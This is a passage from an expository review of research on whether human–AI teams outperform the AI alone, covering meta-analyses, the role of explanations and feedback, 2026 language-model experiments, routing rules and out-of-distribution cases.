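All four kinds of explanation made people agree with the AI significantly more and defend their own correct answers significantly less. The differences in accuracy were not significant. Nobody had a static explanation, so the experiment can't show whether interaction caused these effects or whether any explanation would have. But people with the GPT-4 assistant gave up correct answers significantly more often than people with the dashboard, and were worse at identifying the features the AI relied on. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory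 depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. The figures for correct first answers are rough, because the AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) notes that few researchers have compared conversational explanations with other kinds. There is some evidence that interaction can at least help people understand an explanation. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), participants used AI explanations to identify birds. A static explanation confused 16 of them, and six worked out what it meant by editing the images and seeing what changed, though participants found this editing overwhelming.

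Liu and colleagues suggested that software could propose useful edits, as people may struggle to think of them. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested a related idea by showing people which changes to the input would change the prediction. People followed the AI more often when these explanations gave a range of values, but not significantly more often when they gave a single value. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features of the case. As with the GPT-4 assistant, following the AI more often helps only if people can still reject its mistakes.

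## Do later studies support the finding?

Later studies support Liu and colleagues' finding that human–AI teams rarely beat the AI alone, even when people are about as accurate as the AI. They offer much less evidence on whether teams do relatively better on out-of-distribution examples. A direct replication would train a model on one kind of case, then compare human–AI teams with the model alone on both that kind and another. Two large meta-analyses of human–AI teams and two large experiments with language models in 2026 did not make that comparison, so their support is indirect.

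### The average team does worse than its better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they converted each result to Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

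On average, human–AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Bansal and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a much smaller sample of eight earlier studies.

Vaccaro and colleagues cite Liu, Lai and Tan among studies showing that people and AI together can do better than either alone. This overstates the result, since none of the gains over the AI was significant. The citation doesn't show that Vaccaro's average includes the study, and the article does not list its 74 papers. The study's date and comparisons fit the criteria for inclusion, but Vaccaro's team had to drop many studies that lacked some of the necessary numbers, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025).

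In October 2026, the same team released *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI. AI agents find the papers and extract the results, repeating the process as new papers appear. Across 420 papers, human–AI teams did better than people alone by 0.53. They did worse than the better partner working alone by 0.35, but this figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss is 0.20, which is still significant.

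The update excludes simple classifiers, which rules out Liu and colleagues' experiment, and it shares almost no studies with the 2024 analysis. Two nearly separate bodies of research, on very different kinds of AI, have therefore found human–AI teams failing to outperform the better partner working alone.

### Would a weaker AI make a better partner?

The 2024 average combines opposite results. Teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better than people, but outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI.

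These numbers give reason to expect complementarity under a distribution shift only if the shift makes the AI perform worse than people. In Liu and colleagues' study, it never clearly did.

The meta-analysis provides little evidence about cases where people and the AI perform equally well. According to the supplement to Vaccaro and colleagues' preprint, when people outperformed the AI, teams beat people by 0.40 standard deviations and the AI by 2.20. Subtracting one from the other gives people a rough lead of about 1.8 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the same subtraction gives it a lead of about 1.3. Both gaps are much larger than the one for young ICPSR defendants, where people and the AI nearly tied.

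Relative accuracy is also a moderator, a feature of experiments that is associated with larger or smaller effects but does not necessarily cause them. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. People's accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews was 55% alone and 69% with the AI, while their accuracy at identifying birds was 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

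That may be true, but Cabrera and colleagues changed the task and kept the AI's accuracy the same. A distribution shift makes the AI less accurate at the same task. Perhaps people can see from a photo of a bird that the AI's label is wrong, but can't tell from a fake review that the AI has misjudged it. If so, making the AI worse at spotting fake reviews would not help people recognize its mistakes as they did with birds. Liu and colleagues' results can't settle this either, because the defendants changed along with the AI's accuracy.

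Teams using simple models also did worse, falling short of the better partner by 0.59, compared with 0.02 for teams using deep learning. Liu and colleagues used a simple model, so their failure to find complementarity is what we would expect from these averages. The reason for the difference is harder to determine, because researchers tend to use simple models for different tasks, such as making predictions from a table of numbers.

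### Explanations may need feedback

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Teams fell short of the better partner by 0.25 with explanations and by 0.21 without them. This fits Liu and colleagues' results only loosely, because the analysis recorded whether people got an explanation, not whether they could interact with it.

In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. This is evidence about augmentation, not complementarity, because people can improve just by following a more accurate AI. Vaccaro and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

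The 2024 review suggested that researchers should pay less attention to explanations. Berger's team disagreed, and went back to the same 74 papers to see whether people had been given a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), the published version of their reanalysis, reports that only 10 of the papers included outcome feedback, which is telling people the right answer after each case. Teams fell short of the better partner by 0.31 when people had explanations without feedback, and beat it by 0.30 when they had both.

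The second figure is uncertain, since it comes from only 24 results and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment varied whether people got feedback, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference. The idea is still plausible, because a person who never learns the right answers can find out what the AI relies on but can't find out whether relying on it leads to correct answers.

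Liu and colleagues gave feedback during training, but the six ICPSR training cases left people little opportunity to learn when the AI goes wrong. Courts could not easily offer a better opportunity. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning, and a judge may have to wait two years to find out whether a defendant reoffends within that time.

### Current models make mistakes that people could correct

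Complementarity requires that the AI make mistakes that people don't, and that somebody notice them. Liu and colleagues' results did not separate these two requirements. Two experiments from 2026 measured them separately by collecting answers from unassisted people and from a language model on the same questions.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared the majority answer of several people with the majority answer from 20 attempts by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The questions were about facts, science, long documents and deception. On the test questions, people were right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so somebody who always knew which of the two answers to pick would have scored about 78%.

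Xu and colleagues tried to achieve the possible gain with routing rules, which choose between the human and AI answers to each question based on how confident each side is. The rules reached 69.3% accuracy, 0.4 points better than the AI alone. This was less than a twentieth of the possible gain, because GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger experiment on 3,957 questions, many of which involved checking the behavior of AI systems. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer was correct 62.5% of the time. Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%.

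These percentages depend on the choice of questions. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which models scored below 70%, since a model that is nearly always right leaves people little to correct. For the same reason, Xu and colleagues left one dataset out of their routing tests. GPT-5-mini scored 98.3% on it, so even people who made no mistakes could have raised accuracy by only 1.7 points. As models improve, the room for complementarity on a fixed set of questions shrinks, even if people get better at spotting mistakes.

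### People and routing rules rarely found them

Shi and colleagues also tested whether people could do better with the AI's help. In one version, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini broke the question into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Help | People alone | People with help | Model alone | People right when the model was wrong |
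|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% | 65.3% | 36.7% alone, 20.6% with help |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% | 63.4% | 36.2% alone, 21.8% with help |

The last column matters most. With help, people correctly answered far fewer of the questions that the model got wrong but more of those it got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. People with Gemini's subtasks scored about one point higher than Gemini alone, but the margin of error on that difference is also about one point.

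The candidate answers didn't help, perhaps because people had trouble spotting the right one when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong. On a dataset about deception by AI, people who picked from the list in such cases chose the right answer only 11% of the time, even though it was on the list. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't deferring to it. The rationale for the wrong answer may have been more convincing.

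Two things weaken the comparison. Shi and colleagues describe it as observational, so the help may not have caused all the differences between the groups. On two factual datasets, which make up over a third of the questions, the models could search for information when they answered alone but not when they were helping people. People may have done worse on those questions because the models gave them worse advice than the models' scores alone would suggest.

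Even so, the results fit Liu and colleagues' finding that people sometimes overtrusted the AI more when they could see its predictions. They also count against the comparable-accuracy hypothesis. People and Sonnet were less than three points apart in accuracy and often made different mistakes, yet showing people Sonnet's answers did not make the team more accurate than Sonnet alone.

Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. On a test set of 122 questions, that 0.6-point lead is less than one question. Most of the gain came from accepting good advice. People improved by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller improvement was not significant.

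Routing rules did no better in an experiment by Shi and colleagues, who tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they kept the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below that of the better partner working alone. Choosing rules this way should have inflated their results, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the failure.

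Berger and colleagues are more optimistic about combining human and AI answers by formula. They write that complementarity is well documented when researchers merge independent judgments statistically, and cite a method by Steyvers and colleagues that combines both partners' confidence. The 2026 results don't refute this, but they show that the approach can fail when the confidence scores are poor indicators of who is right.

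### What is out-of-distribution for a language model?

None of these experiments shows what happens when a language model handles out-of-distribution cases, partly because those cases are hard to identify. Liu and colleagues could make young defendants out-of-distribution for their model because they controlled its entire training set.

Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text, and their developers rarely publish a full list of it. That text almost certainly includes material about young defendants. It may even include the COMPAS records, which ProPublica put online, along with the outcomes the model would have to predict. A case can also resemble the training text in some ways and differ from it in others. For example, the text might contain a great deal about bail law but nothing about how one county's courts record missed hearings.

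Neither of the 2026 experiments avoids this problem. Shi and colleagues held out two datasets from the routing rules, but not from the language models. Xu and colleagues selected questions on which GPT-5-mini's confidence was low, but those questions may have been hard for it and still similar to its training data.

Researchers could instead test models on events after their training ended, or on private records that never appeared online. This would rule out memorized answers, but the new cases could still resemble the training data. For example, a court's 2026 defendants may look just like its 2024 defendants. To recreate the 2021 design, researchers would probably have to train a language model themselves and leave out a known kind of case, which would be expensive and limit them to smaller models.

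The people using a model face the same uncertainty. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study it mathematically. They imagine a person who makes a numerical forecast, sees the AI's forecast and wants to combine the two. If the person knows exactly how both forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in the AI's forecast is useful. If not, the person needs a rule that cannot make things worse under any possibility they take seriously. In Byun and Wilder's basic model, a rule that gives the AI's forecast some positive weight is guaranteed to help only if:

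γ < δ × *n*

Here δ is the smallest covariance the person thinks possible between the AI's forecast and the truth, and γ is the largest they think possible between their own errors and the AI's. Covariance measures how much two quantities move together. The last term, *n*, is the share of the variation in the person's own forecasts that is error.

Suppose *n* is 0.4 and the person is sure that δ is at least 0.5. The rule is then safe as long as γ is below 0.2. If the person suspects that the AI has never seen a case like this one and lowers that minimum to 0.1, the limit on γ drops to 0.04. The AI may still be as useful as before, but the person can no longer count on it unless the two make almost unrelated mistakes.

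Byun and Wilder then compared the errors of people and language models on forecasting and social science questions, and found a positive correlation. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. They also test only for augmentation, so a team using a rule that passes their test could still perform worse than the AI alone.
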